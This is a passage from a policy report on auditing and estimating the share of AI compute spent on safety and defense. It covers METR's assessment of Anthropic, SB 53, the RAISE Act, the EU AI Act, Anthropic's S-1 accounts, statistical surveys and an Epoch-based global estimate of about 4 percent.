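Two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had covered another part of that report for METR. Anthropic could have redacted anything or blocked publication, but it redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. The contrast suggests that evaluators with more access can publish a smaller share of what they see. With a safety share, the secrets would be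 in the descriptions of sampled projects, not in the percentage itself. If a company withheld 12 of the 30 descriptions, the auditor could still publish that number, the share of compute those projects used, and whether the company had labeled them correctly.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for having the assessment at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version. An audit of compute could set different levels of access from the start, so that the public sees a percentage, a regulator sees the project descriptions, and only the auditor sees the full logs.

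### Costs and incentives

The METR assessment gives a rough idea of what an audit costs. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, and held around fifteen interviews. If each of 26 reports a year took as much work, one company would need roughly 15 full-time auditors. At an illustrative $400,000 each, they would cost $6 million a year, a small sum for a company that rents or owns 100,000 AI chips. Regular audits should take less work, because the auditors would have to learn the company's systems only once.

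It may be harder to find enough auditors who understand the research and have no stake in the result. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Using several organizations would help if one became too friendly with the company, but each additional one would increase the risk of secrets leaking.

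Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them. Companies rarely make standardized safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Compute is easier to audit because GPU-hours can be counted without understanding the risk. But labeling those hours as safety work depends on expert judgment, so her concern applies more to the safety share than to the company's total.

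Companies will also be tempted to choose labels that please whoever reads the report. An auditor can measure how much this matters by labeling a sample without seeing the company's answers. Suppose the auditor samples 200 GPU-hours from all of a company's R&D. The company labeled 12 of them (6 percent) as safety research. The auditor agrees about 8 of those and finds another 5 among the rest, for a total of 13 (6.5 percent). The totals nearly match, but the company and the auditor disagree about 9 of the 17 GPU-hours that either of them called safety research. Publishing only the totals would make the labels look far more reliable than they are.

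## What laws, stock market filings and official surveys could require

Audits like those Dean and Larsen propose will be voluntary unless a government requires them. AI companies already have other legal duties to report or publish information, and fairly small changes to a few of these could require companies to report a compute figure. The current duties provide at most part of the denominator, the world's total AI inference.

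### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, follow and conspicuously publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days.

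SB 53 doesn't reveal how much compute goes to inference in total or how much of that goes to safety and defense. The law uses compute only to decide which models it covers, and it counts the compute for training and later fine-tuning but not for running the finished model for customers. The framework it requires from companies has to address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, so most companies will describe their monitoring, but they can do so without revealing how much compute the monitors use.

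The law could still make a promise about compute enforceable. If a company's framework says 10 percent of its R&D compute will go to safety research and the company provides only 4 percent, it has failed to comply with its framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI made its 2023 pledge in a blog post, before any such law existed. The threat is mild, though, because a company can drop the promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, and because $1 million buys only a year's use of about 57 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour.

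New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also doesn't require developers to disclose how much inference goes to safety and defense or how much they run in total. But it creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee AI developers, and that office's power to make rules may let New York ask about compute without passing another law.

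Congress could override both states' laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would displace significant parts of state law. He also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who counts the company's role in SB 53 among its costly acts for safety and says it argued for a stronger version.

### The EU's AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document the "computational resources used to train the model" and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". The compute requirement therefore covers only training. The wording of the energy requirement doesn't limit it to training, but a developer who doesn't know the figure may estimate it from compute.

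Companies can sign an EU code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act, and its documentation form does cover inference. The form includes the computation a model needs to complete a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. If a model performs 10^12 operations per token, the company would report 10^17 operations for that task. To calculate the company's total inference, a regulator would also need the number of tokens each model processed in a year, which the form doesn't include. Safeguard classifiers probably won't be reported, because the form covers only general-purpose models and a classifier does one narrow job.

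The code's chapter on safety and security, which is for developers of the most capable models, comes closest to addressing the numerator. Companies that sign it agree to give the people who manage serious risks appropriate resources, including "computational resources". The code sets no amount, but the European Commission can demand further information to check compliance, so it could probably ask how much compute the risk team requested and received.

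The public would not see the answer, because officials must protect companies' trade secrets. The penalties are much larger than California's. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the rules or giving misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with annual revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

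### What Anthropic told investors

Investors care about compute because it is an AI company's biggest cost. They first saw Anthropic's accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the figure for the first half of the year. Anthropic's next filing extended the accounts to September. The investment research company Sacra's profile, *Anthropic*, puts compute and infrastructure expense for the nine months at $18.8 billion, against revenue of $33.2 billion.

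This gives a rough denominator, in dollars, that covers everything the company does. Separating the cost of serving customers from the cost of research takes more work. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* discusses an 85 percent margin. If that is what Anthropic keeps after paying to serve its customers, and if it held throughout the first half of 2026, serving them cost about $2.4 billion of the $16.3 billion they paid. That is 27 percent of the compute and infrastructure expense, which leaves 73 percent for everything else.

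Gan gives the same figure, at least 73 percent, for the share of one frontier lab's compute spending that goes to uses other than serving paying customers. The match suggests that the lab is Anthropic and that this reading of the margin is about right. It makes sense that the figure is a minimum, because the cost of serving customers usually includes some things other than compute, such as payment fees.

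The split looked different a year earlier. Epoch AI used press reports from before the filing to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which puts inference at about 40 percent of the total. Anthropic may have since become much more efficient at serving customers, or it may have expanded research faster. The two figures may also define inference differently. If the later one counts only paying customers, it moves conversations with free users out of inference and into the other category.

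Neither Sacra's breakdown of the accounts nor the one in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) lists safety as a cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It would have a reason to do so in a document for investors, who may pay less for the shares if the safety budget is large. In a report for regulators, it would have a reason to make the budget look large. Requiring the same figure in both documents would make it riskier to understate or overstate the budget.

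Anthropic publishes a measure it calls compute efficiency, revenue divided by compute and infrastructure expense. Tully reports 2.08 for the second quarter, and Sacra gives 1.72 for the third. Protective work that brings in no revenue lowers the ratio. If Anthropic had spent another $500 million monitoring its own agents in the third quarter, the ratio would have been 1.64.

Some of the price of safety never appears as a cost in a company's accounts. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who were breaking its rules supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue over the nine months. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If the company had banned them all on January 1, its accounts would have shown lower revenue and probably a lower compute expense, but no spending on safety.

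### What dollars leave out

Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, object that the filing omits token volumes, revenue per token, cost per token, and how much of Anthropic's contracted computing capacity is already in use. They point out that US regulators make oil and gas producers report their output, the average price they get and the average cost of producing a barrel, using common definitions. They want the same for AI developers, including a common definition of a token.

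Nobody now has a physical measure of total external inference to use as a denominator. Strauss and O'Reilly's rule would provide one in tokens, though each model would need a separate count. The total would leave out internal inference, because the rule covers only tokens that models process for customers.

Changes in compute prices can also distort a share measured in dollars. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic's compute costs rose 77 percent in the third quarter while revenue rose 47 percent, mainly because the company spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Suppose a company uses 80 million GPU-hours at $2 each and another 20 million at $6, for a total of $280 million. Its safety researchers use 6 million GPU-hours, or 6 percent of the hours. They account for 4.3 percent of the cost if they use the $2 hours and 12.9 percent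 if they use the $6 hours.

Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service from cloud providers, but it is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion worth from Broadcom over five-year terms. Accountants treat these leases more like investments and spread the cost over time. An hour of the same safety test can therefore be recorded at a different cost and on a different date depending on whether it ran on a leased chip or a cloud provider's chip.

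### Why accountants don't sort by purpose

Accounts exist to show whether a business makes money. Accountants match the cost of serving customers with the revenue those customers bring in, so that investors can see the profit on each sale. They keep the cost of developing future products separate, because it might pay off years later or never. What the work protects doesn't affect either calculation, so protective compute ends up in several places:

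| What the compute does | Where the cost usually goes |
|---|---|
| Screens paying customers' conversations for misuse | Cost of revenue |
| Screens free users' conversations | Cost of revenue or marketing |
| Tests whether a new model lies | Research and development |
| Monitors the researchers' coding agents | Research and development |
| Monitors an agent that pays the company's bills | Administration |
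| Looks for intruders on the company's network | Administration, or divided among departments |

A US accounting rule that applies to annual reports from 2027 will require public companies to split their main expense lines into parts such as pay and depreciation. These parts describe what a company bought, not what the purchases were for. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure line is already this kind of category.

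Another rule could occasionally reveal what a company spends on safety compute. It requires public companies to disclose significant expenses that they regularly report to their top decision maker as part of a division's results. If Anthropic's accountants gave Amodei a monthly total for safety compute, and the amount were large enough, the company might have to publish it. The rule also gives a company that wants to keep the total secret a reason not to prepare it.

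US securities law requires companies to report spending by purpose in at least one case. They must describe any material effect that complying with government regulations has on their spending, including their estimated investment in environmental control facilities. Regulators could add safety compute to this requirement, but it would cover only what the law required a company to do, so it would exclude an AI developer's voluntary safety research.

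### Liability for a false figure

On November 10, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out an offer of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Its cover states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews what a company discloses and can ask for more, but it does not audit the numbers. Outside accountants audited Anthropic's annual accounts but not its 2026 results.

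Much of the enforcement happens through lawsuits. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and the banks selling the shares can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, and auditors are liable only for the parts they certified. Anyone who lies in the statement can go to prison for up to five years.

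If Anthropic sold all 825 million shares and the discovery of a false figure then lowered the share price by $2, investors could claim up to $1.65 billion. By comparison, the company would pay at most $1 million under SB 53 for a false statement about its safety framework.

But investors can recover only what the error cost them. If a company reported a safety share of 6 percent in its registration statement when the true figure was 3 percent, and the stock price didn't move when the truth came out, investors would have nothing to claim. A court might also decide that the figure was never material. A false dollar total for compute would almost certainly be material, so the law protects the denominator of the safety share much better than the numerator.

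Investors have even less protection when a company publishes its safety share on its website. An investor who sued over the figure would normally have to prove that it was material and that the company either meant to deceive people or was reckless.

### How statisticians count environmental spending

Government statisticians already count some spending by purpose. Many countries publish accounts of environmental protection spending, under a framework that the United Nations maintains, even though factories don't record that spending separately and a new furnace may be both cleaner and more productive.

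Under the main rule, spending counts if its primary purpose is to prevent, reduce or eliminate pollution or other damage to the environment. A filter on a factory chimney counts in full, but a new delivery route that saves fuel does not if the company chose it to deliver parcels sooner.

For equipment with mixed purposes, statisticians count only the extra cost. If a cleaner furnace costs $1.2 million and an ordinary one that does the same job costs $1 million, they count $200,000 as spending on environmental protection.

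Suppose a hospital uses 6,000 GPU-hours a year on a separate monitor that checks an AI agent's actions for leaks of patient data. Under the primary-purpose rule, all 6,000 count toward safety and defense. The hospital also uses 50,000 GPU-hours on a scheduling model that sometimes detects a stolen password because someone is booking appointments at three in the morning. None of those hours count, because the model's purpose is scheduling.

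The agent answers questions about bills. An ordinary version would need 100,000 GPU-hours, but the hospital uses one that rereads each draft for other patients' details before sending it, which takes 130,000. Under the rule that counts only the extra computing time, 30,000 of these hours are protective. Adding the hospital's other 6,000 protective hours gives 36,000 out of 186,000, or 19 percent. Counting none of the agent's hours as protective would give 3 percent, and counting all of them would give 73 percent.

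The rule about extra cost is a good compromise between those extremes, but it needs an ordinary version for comparison. When every furnace on the market is clean, nobody can say what a dirty one would have cost. Similarly, if every billing agent checked its drafts, the hospital's 30,000 GPU-hours would no longer be counted, even though its patients were just as well protected. Asking companies to run the agent briefly on test questions with the check switched off would keep the comparison possible for longer.

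The accounts also cover services bought from specialists. A factory that pays a waste company reports the payment, and the waste company reports its trucks and staff. Statisticians treat the payment as use of a service and the trucks and staff as part of its production, to avoid counting the same work twice. The hospital might pay a security firm to run its monitor on chips that the firm rents from a cloud provider. All three could report the same 6,000 GPU-hours, but only the hospital's figure should count toward total use.

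The US Census Bureau once ran a dedicated survey of what manufacturers spent on reducing pollution. It covered most years from 1973 to 1994, then 1999 and 2005. For 2005, the last year surveyed, manufacturers reported $20.7 billion in operating costs and $5.9 billion in new investment. A similar survey of AI safety spending would need continued government funding, because the trend would be more useful than any one year's total.

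### Keeping each company's answer secret

Companies answer official surveys partly because nobody outside the statistical office sees their returns. In the United States, a Census Bureau employee who reveals a return can face five years in prison, and regulators cannot use the returns against a company. This confidentiality is a big advantage over public disclosure for companies that worry about rivals. Companies also have much less reason to exaggerate, because outsiders can't praise or punish them for figures that stay secret.

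Keeping each company's answer secret is harder when a few companies dominate an industry. Before publishing a total, a statistical office checks whether one company could use it to work out another's answer. For example, the office might withhold the total if the second-largest company could use it to estimate the largest one's figure to within 15 percent. The table applies this rule to two imaginary industries with four AI developers each. Its figures are in millions of GPU-hours spent on safety.

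| | Evenly matched industry | Dominated industry |
|---|---|---|
| Largest developer | 50 | 60 |
| Second largest | 40 | 35 |
| The other two together | 10 | 5 |
| Published total | 100 | 100 |
| Second largest's estimate of the largest | 60 | 65 |
| Error in that estimate | 20% | 8% |
| Can the office publish? | Yes | No |

If an industry is dominated by a few companies, as frontier AI may well be, the second-largest can estimate the largest's figure by subtracting its own from the published total. A statistical office could combine developers with cloud providers and security firms until the total was safe to publish, but then readers couldn't tell how much of it came from developers. It could also ask the largest company for permission to publish, as statistical offices sometimes do.

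### Surveys that already ask about AI

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks companies every two weeks whether they have used AI recently, and supplements have asked what kinds of AI they use and for which tasks. The EU's annual survey of computer use in businesses, which covers those with at least 10 employees, asks in more detail what companies that use AI use it for. The options include marketing, production, accounting and computer security.

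One official survey already counts businesses that use AI for something close to cyber defense, but it doesn't ask how much they use. A bakery chain whose email filter runs on AI ticks the same box as a bank with a thousand chips searching for intruders around the clock. Neither survey asks about GPU-hours, monitoring of AI systems, or safety research. Their results therefore can't be used to calculate the compute spent on safety and defense or the total spent on AI inference, though statisticians could use them to choose which businesses to send a longer form.

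The longer form might need only two questions. The first would be how much the business spent last year on running AI models, including tokens, rented chips and the running costs of its own chips. The second would be what percentage of that spending went mainly to cyber defense, to monitoring AI systems, to safety research and to verification. Most businesses buy AI by the token or the month, so they could answer more easily in dollars than in GPU-hours.

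Many could not answer at all for the AI inside products they buy. The bakery chain probably doesn't know whether its email filter uses a language model, let alone what the model costs to run. Statisticians would have to ask the company that sells the filter, as they ask waste companies about waste.

The main strength of a survey like this is that it could reach businesses that run open-weight models on their own machines. The answers would be rough, because few businesses measure their inference by purpose and finance staff would often have to guess.

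### Voluntary questionnaires

Campaign groups and researchers can send out a questionnaire without waiting for a law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, none of which is named for compute or spending. The closest are "Technical AI Safety Research" and "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions". A panel of seven experts grades the companies on the evidence in each area.

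The institute also sends the companies a survey of 34 questions. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about internal use of models, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. A question on the share of R&D compute that goes to safety would fit easily among the last nine. It would have to specify the period covered and how to count mixed-purpose work.

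Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and all four got overall grades of D- or F. Taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so companies have some reason to reply. Nobody audits their answers, but a company that gave the institute one figure and its investors another would have to explain the difference.

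### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Whom it covers | What they report | Who checks | Who sees it | What remains invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Safety frameworks, incidents, summaries of risk assessments | California's attorney general | The public sees frameworks, and the state sees the rest | All shares of compute, and anyone who only uses models |
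| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same developers | Frameworks and incidents | New York's new office and attorney general | The public and the state | The same |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Training compute, energy, computation for a benchmark task | The European Commission | Mostly officials | Total inference, its purpose, and military use |
| US securities law | Companies that sell shares to the US public | Compute costs in dollars, if material | Auditors, the SEC, and investors who sue | Everyone | Purpose, privately held companies, and most foreign ones |
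| Existing business surveys | Samples of businesses | Whether they use AI, and in the EU for what | Statistical offices | Everyone sees totals | Amount of compute, governments, and very small firms in the EU |
| A survey of protective spending (hypothetical) | Samples of businesses, plus specialist suppliers | Spending on AI by main purpose | Statistical offices | Everyone sees totals | Secret government use, and countries that don't take part |
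| AI Safety Index survey | Nine AI companies, if they reply | Safety practices | Nobody audits the answers | Everyone | Companies that don't reply, and all users |

Foreign companies are a smaller problem for the EU than for the others, because its AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model there, wherever they are based. But a Chinese developer that sells only in China has no duty to any of these authorities. Statistical offices in other countries could fill the gap if they all asked the same questions, as they do for environmental spending. They would have to agree on where to count a job that a German hospital sends to an American company's chips in Ireland. Counting it in the user's country seems best, since the user knows what the job was for.

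Secret government use is the hardest to measure. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and business surveys don't go to spy agencies. An intelligence service that runs its own copy of a model to guard its network would appear in none of these reports. A government could include that work in a broad total for all its computing without revealing much, but outsiders couldn't tell how much of the total was AI, or how much of the AI was used for protection.

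## A global estimate from public figures

No law or survey yet provides a breakdown of the world's AI compute by purpose, so any estimate of the global share going to safety and defense has to rely on estimates of how many AI chips exist and who uses them. Epoch AI publishes detailed estimates of both.

### How many chips there are

In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold mainly from sellers' revenue. For Nvidia, it splits each period's revenue among chip models, using what the company tells investors, and then divides each model's share by its price. If Nvidia earned $20 billion from a chip that costs $40,000 (invented numbers), it sold about 500,000 of them. Epoch checks the results against Nvidia's own shipment figures. It converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing peak 8-bit calculations per second, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3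 million H100s. Epoch gives most of its estimates a 90 percent range spanning a factor of about two.

By this method, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Not all of them were running, because data centers need time to install new chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were working if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's 10 to 15 percent is its share of these working chips, and its share of all chips sold would be about 9 percent.

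Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. This only weakly confirms Epoch's figure, because the same chapter takes much of its other data from Epoch. The Stanford figure falls between Epoch's 20 million and the earlier "more than 15 million" in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so the two groups may have counted at different times.

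No newer total seems to have been published, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If chip companies had sold 16 million H100-equivalents by September 2025, the same growth would bring the total to about 42 million by September 2026. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

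### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had at the end of 2025. The evidence is much better for some developers than for others.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for electrical capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
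| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about its data centers |
| All five | 6.13 million | | |

OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch estimated how many of each type of chip that much power could run, assuming that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. This gave 1.74 million H100-equivalents. As a check, Epoch divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by the price of a GPU-hour, which gave 1.64 million.

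For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is deciding how much of each company's compute to attribute to its AI lab. Google's chief financial officer said about half of the company's machine-learning compute served the cloud business in 2025. That half includes chips rented to other companies and chips running DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. The other half supports Gemini's consumer products, DeepMind's research, and older uses such as choosing advertisements. Epoch guesses DeepMind's share of each half and estimates that DeepMind accounts for 46 percent of Google's working chips, with a range of 32 to 67 percent. It calls the equivalent estimate for Meta "pretty rough".

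Together, the five developers had 38 percent of the world's compute if 16 million H100-equivalents were working, or 51 percent if 12 million were. Recommendation systems, image and video models, smaller AI developers and open-weight models probably used much of the rest.

### Models served through partner clouds

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and runs them on its own chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do the same with Anthropic's models. These chips could count as the developer's compute, because they run its models, or as the cloud provider's, because the provider controls them.

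Epoch AI follows the companies' accounting. Anthropic pays for the compute and records all the revenue, so Epoch includes these chips in Anthropic's total, where they make up roughly 10 percent. OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's chips and received only 20 percent of the revenue, so Epoch leaves them out, though they might add another 25 percent to OpenAI's fleet. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue.

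Including all such chips would raise the leading developers' share of world compute by up to about 5 percentage points. It would also lower the share of that compute used for R&D, because a developer can't use a partner's chips for its experiments. If OpenAI used half of its own 1.74 million H100-equivalents for R&D and Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on another 0.43 million, the R&D share would fall from 50 to 40 percent.

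### Research, training and serving customers

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference for customers in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Most of the R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to the final training runs behind released models.

About 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to R&D, according to press reports Epoch used. Estimates for Google DeepMind conflict. Epoch's reading of Google's accounts weakly suggests that R&D used about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 63 percent of DeepMind's total. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used roughly 40 percent of all Google's compute, which would be 87 percent of DeepMind's total. Epoch gives no split for Meta or SpaceXAI.

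The compute-weighted average for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 is about 54 percent. Anthropic's later accounts suggest that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. The estimate below assumes 65 percent for all five developers.

### Building the estimate

Suppose the five developers use 45 percent of the world's AI compute. This is about halfway between 38 and 51 percent, and it allows for their probable growth since 2025. If 65 percent of it goes to R&D, and every developer gives safety research the 6 percent of R&D compute that Anthropic reported, then

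0.45 × 0.65 × 0.06 ≈ 0.018,

so their safety research takes about 1.8 percent of the world's AI compute.

AI companies also use inference to monitor their own agents. If half of R&D compute is inference, and monitors cover a quarter of that inference at the 20 percent overhead OpenAI reported, they add 5 percent to R&D inference and use 4.8 percent of the combined amount. If safeguard classifiers for customers' traffic add 5 percent to the compute used to serve customers, they also use 4.8 percent of the combined compute for serving and safeguards. Anthropic has published overheads ranging from about 1 percent to 24 percent for its own classifiers.

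The last two rows of the next table are little more than guesses. They are based on the assumptions that 3 percent of customers' use is cyber defense or software verification, and that everyone outside the five developers uses 1 percent of their AI compute for protective work of any kind.

| Protective work | Calculation | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety research | 45% × 65% × 6% | 1.76% |
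| Monitoring of their own agents | 45% × 65% × 50% × 4.8% | 0.70% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 45% × 35% × 4.8% | 0.75% |
| Customers' defense and verification | 15% × 3% | 0.45% |
| Everyone else's protective work | 55% × 1% | 0.55% |
| Total | | 4.2% |

The 15 percent in the fourth line is customer use with the classifiers subtracted. The table assumes that Anthropic's 6 percent excludes monitoring. If it doesn't, the total counts some monitoring twice.

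The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. The ranges are judgments about what is plausible, except where a source gives a range.

| Input | Central value | Basis | Range tried | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers' share of world compute | 45% | Estimated from Epoch's figures | 38–51% | 3.7–4.6% |
| R&D share of their compute | 65% | Assumed, with reports for two companies | 50–75% | 4.2% throughout |
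| Safety research's share of R&D compute | 6% | Measured at Anthropic for one week, assumed for the others | 1–15% | 2.7–6.8% |
| Inference's share of R&D compute | 50% | Assumed | 30–70% | 3.9–4.5% |
| Share of R&D inference that monitors cover | 25% | Assumed | 5–100% | 3.6–5.9% |
| Overhead of those monitors | 20% | Estimated by OpenAI, assumed for the others | 1–40% | 3.5–4.8% |
| Overhead of safeguard classifiers | 5% | Assumed, within Anthropic's published figures | 1–24% | 3.6–6.4% |
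| Defense and verification share of customers' use | 3% | Assumed | 0.5–10% | 3.8–5.3% |
| Protective share of everyone else's compute | 1% | Assumed | 0.1–5% | 3.7–6.4% |

The total depends most on safety research's share of R&D compute. The range for that share is wide because four of the five developers have published no figure, and because counting mixed-purpose work as safety could raise Anthropic's share to 15 percent or more. Knowing the world's chip stock more precisely would narrow the estimate much less. The split of compute between R&D and customers hardly affects the total, because the central estimates of the protective share are similar for both.

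This ranking depends on the ranges. If everyone else might devote as much as 10 percent of their compute to protective work, the top of that range would be 9.2 percent, and their share would become the biggest unknown. No good evidence supports choosing 5 percent over 10.

The total would be 0.5 percent if every input except the R&D share were at the low end of its range, and 19 percent if those inputs were all at the high end. Both cases are unlikely. Treating the errors as independent and combining them as the square root of the sum of their squares gives a range of roughly 2 to 9 percent.

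### The same sum for inference

To calculate a share of inference alone, we have to exclude training. In this example, half of the developers' R&D compute is inference, and that half is 14.6 percent of the world's AI compute. Serving customers, including running the classifiers, uses another 15.8 percent. If 60 percent of everyone else's compute is inference, that adds 33 percent, which brings inference to about 63 percent of the total.

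Monitoring, classifiers and customers' defense are all inference, so they stay as they were. Suppose half of safety research is inference too, along with 60 percent of everyone else's protective work. The protective total falls to 3.1 percent of the world's AI compute, and

3.1 / 63.4 ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percent of inference.

The splits between training and inference are all assumptions, but they affect the result less than safety research's share of R&D compute does. If inference's share of everyone else's compute rises from 40 to 80 percent, the result falls from 5.7 to 4.3 percent. If its share of safety researchers' compute rises from 20 to 90 percent, the result rises from 4.1 to 6.0 percent. Varying safety research's share of R&D compute from 1 to 15 percent moves the result from 3.7 to 7.0 percent.

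H100-equivalents are also a poorer unit for inference than for training, because the speed of running a model often depends more on how fast a chip can move data than on how fast it can calculate. Epoch has a separate index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. If companies run their customers' agents on the newest chips and their monitors on old ones, monitoring's share of H100-equivalents will overstate its share of the work.

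### What the estimate leaves out

The world total includes China, but nobody has published a figure for how much of its AI compute goes to protective work. The number of chips there is also uncertain. The newsletter post *Weekly* quotes The New York Times as saying that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 by then (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) and that these made up about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. The two totals may cover different groups of owners, but they differ by more than SpaceXAI's whole fleet.

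The estimate assigns no separate share to open-weight models. If a hospital runs one on rented Nvidia chips, the world total includes those chips, but Epoch's data on the five developers does not show that the hospital is using them. The estimate excludes a small model that a volunteer runs on a laptop to check code, because Epoch counts only dedicated AI chips.

Epoch's sales data covers chips from five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The total leaves out most chips that companies design for their own use. Epoch's estimate for Meta, for example, omits the company's own MTIA chips, which it made in fairly small numbers in 2025. Epoch also doesn't subtract retired chips, though it expects this to matter little because most of the stock is recent.

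The total also includes chips that governments buy from Nvidia, though their owners and uses may be secret. The 1 percent share assumed for everyone outside the five developers has to cover protective work in all these places. If governments used 5 percent of the world's AI compute and devoted a fifth of it to defending their networks, that alone would be 1 percent of the world total, nearly twice what the estimate allows for this whole group.

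### How far to trust outside estimates

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave a reason to doubt outside estimates of compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Those models include some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that many models used far fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

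Anthropic had corrected an outsider before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a note from a writer who said Anthropic had told them that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

An outsider can estimate a model's training compute by counting operations, which requires knowing the model's size and how much text it was trained on, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. Epoch AI prefers to count operations because the hardware method usually takes more assumptions. But Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models, so neither method has firm inputs for them.

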